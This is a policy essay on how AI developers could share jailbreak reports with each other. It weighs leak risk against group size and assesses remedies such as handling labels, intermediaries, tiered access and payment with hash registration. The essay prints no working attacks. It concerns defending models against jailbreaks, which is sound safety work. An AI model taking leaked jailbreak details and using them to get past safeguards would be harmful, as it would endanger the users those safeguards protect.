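A shared jailbreak can reach attackers if a member of the sharing group is careless, an employee sells it or someone breaks into the channel. The danger lasts until the slowest member has fixed its model. If a company patches in two days, a leak of its report poses little risk to the company itself but could be used against a rival that takes two months.

Gal-Or and Ghose describe two early cases at CERT, the US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. In January 2003 a security company cut ties with CERT, accusing the centre of passing the company's reports to third parties, including potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. Leaks are still a problem, as the PHP leak of October 2026 shows.

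With more members, more people look for flaws and attackers have fewer unprotected companies to move to. But each new member could also leak a report. The table assumes that each company takes 50 days on average to find a flaw, as in the earlier slow-discovery example, and that each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking a report before everyone has a fix.

| Members | Average time until one finds the flaw | Chance of a leak |
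|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 days | 8% |
| 10 | 5 days | 17% |
| 30 | Under 2 days | 44% |

Going from 5 members to 10 saves five days, while adding another 20 saves only about three more and greatly increases the risk. The 2% leak rate is invented, and nobody has published a real one for AI companies. But the pattern holds for any similar rate, which is a reason to send the most dangerous details to a small group and safer information to a larger one. Admitting xAI would help more than the table shows, because attackers already use Grok as an alternative to members' models.

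### Remedies for withholding

AI developers have tried some of the usual remedies, but they have published little about the results.

| Remedy | Tried by AI developers? | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Yes, through the Forum | No public record of violations or enforcement |
| Handling labels | Not publicly | None |
| Trusted intermediary | Yes, the Forum | Safety improvements reported, without numbers |
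| Anonymous submission | Not publicly | None |
| Tiered access | Yes, in the competition on AI agents | Developers received only some of the attacks |
| Duty to contribute | Only as individual promises | No measured effect on sharing |

#### Limits on use and handling labels

The Forum's rules on using shared information address the fear that a rival will use a warning to improve its own product. They work only if a company believes it could detect a violation or trusts its rivals not to commit one. They also don't reduce the embarrassment of disclosing a failure, since rivals learn of the failure even if they use the report only for safety.

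Handling labels show recipients how widely they may share information. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams commonly use, "red" information is for the individual recipients only and "green" information may be shared within a community. Labels prevent honest mistakes, such as forwarding a jailbreak to a contractor, but they can't stop someone who intends to leak information. They also add work, and Mermoud and colleagues argue that too many rules on labelling and storage are likely to discourage people from sharing. AI companies could limit this work by using a few standard labels and having software apply a default.

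#### Intermediaries and anonymous reports

A trusted intermediary can remove company names from reports, combine similar ones and keep track of who contributes. The Forum is well placed to do this for its members. But its members fund it, so it may be reluctant to confront one that contributes nothing. It would also become a target for theft if it stored details of unpatched flaws.

Anonymity protects a company from embarrassment, but it is hard to achieve in a group of six. A report that describes how an attack bypassed Claude's filters obviously comes from someone with access to Anthropic's records. Anonymity also makes it harder for members to punish companies that withhold information, because they can't see who contributes. An intermediary could solve this by hiding names from members while keeping its own count of each company's contributions. The sender would still have to remove details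 that identify its model, and a recipient may need some of those details to reproduce the attack.

#### Tiered access

In a tiered system, only some recipients get the full information. The competition on AI agents worked this way, with two government institutes receiving more than the developers did. This protected Anthropic, for example, but it withheld a warning that OpenAI could probably have used.

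The tiers could instead depend on how well a company protects information and how quickly it fixes flaws. A small group might receive working jailbreaks, while others would receive a description and a test they could run through the intermediary. Gekker and colleagues list vetting staff for access to sensitive AI capabilities as one of their priorities, and this vetting would help decide who belongs in the small group. Smaller companies might object that established rivals were setting the conditions for joining.

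#### Duties to contribute, and payment

Requiring companies to contribute would directly address free-riding, but they could easily meet a simple quota with worthless reports. A company could use a language model to turn one jailbreak into 1,000 variants, for example, and appear generous while revealing almost nothing new. The intermediary would have to judge whether reports were new and useful, and a company that had found nothing would need a way to prove it.

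A legal duty to report breaches could also change how companies spend their security budgets. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, model companies that must report breaches to an authority, which then warns others. They predict that such companies will spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, though the duty can still benefit society under some conditions.

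Payment might work better for a company that finds many flaws and learns little from its rivals. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* proposes a club for the companies that remove fake bank websites. Members would send their lists of sites to a trusted third party, and an auditor would periodically count what each had gained. If A found 200 sites that B had missed and B found 100 that A had missed, B would pay A for the difference.

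Companies could cheat by claiming they had already found whatever a rival sent them. The proposal is to plant fake entries in the shared list and catch anyone who claims to have discovered them independently. AI companies could also use hashes, which Anthropic already publishes so that it can later prove it had a description of a flaw by a certain date. A Forum member could register a hash whenever it found a jailbreak, and would have to pay for a rival's report unless it had already registered the same jailbreak. Two companies rarely describe a jailbreak in identical words, so an auditor would still have to compare the descriptions.

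The fee for sharing jailbreaks would need to be large enough to matter to companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. It would also need to reward speed. If an old jailbreak earned as much as a new one, a company could fix its own model before sharing and still collect the full fee.
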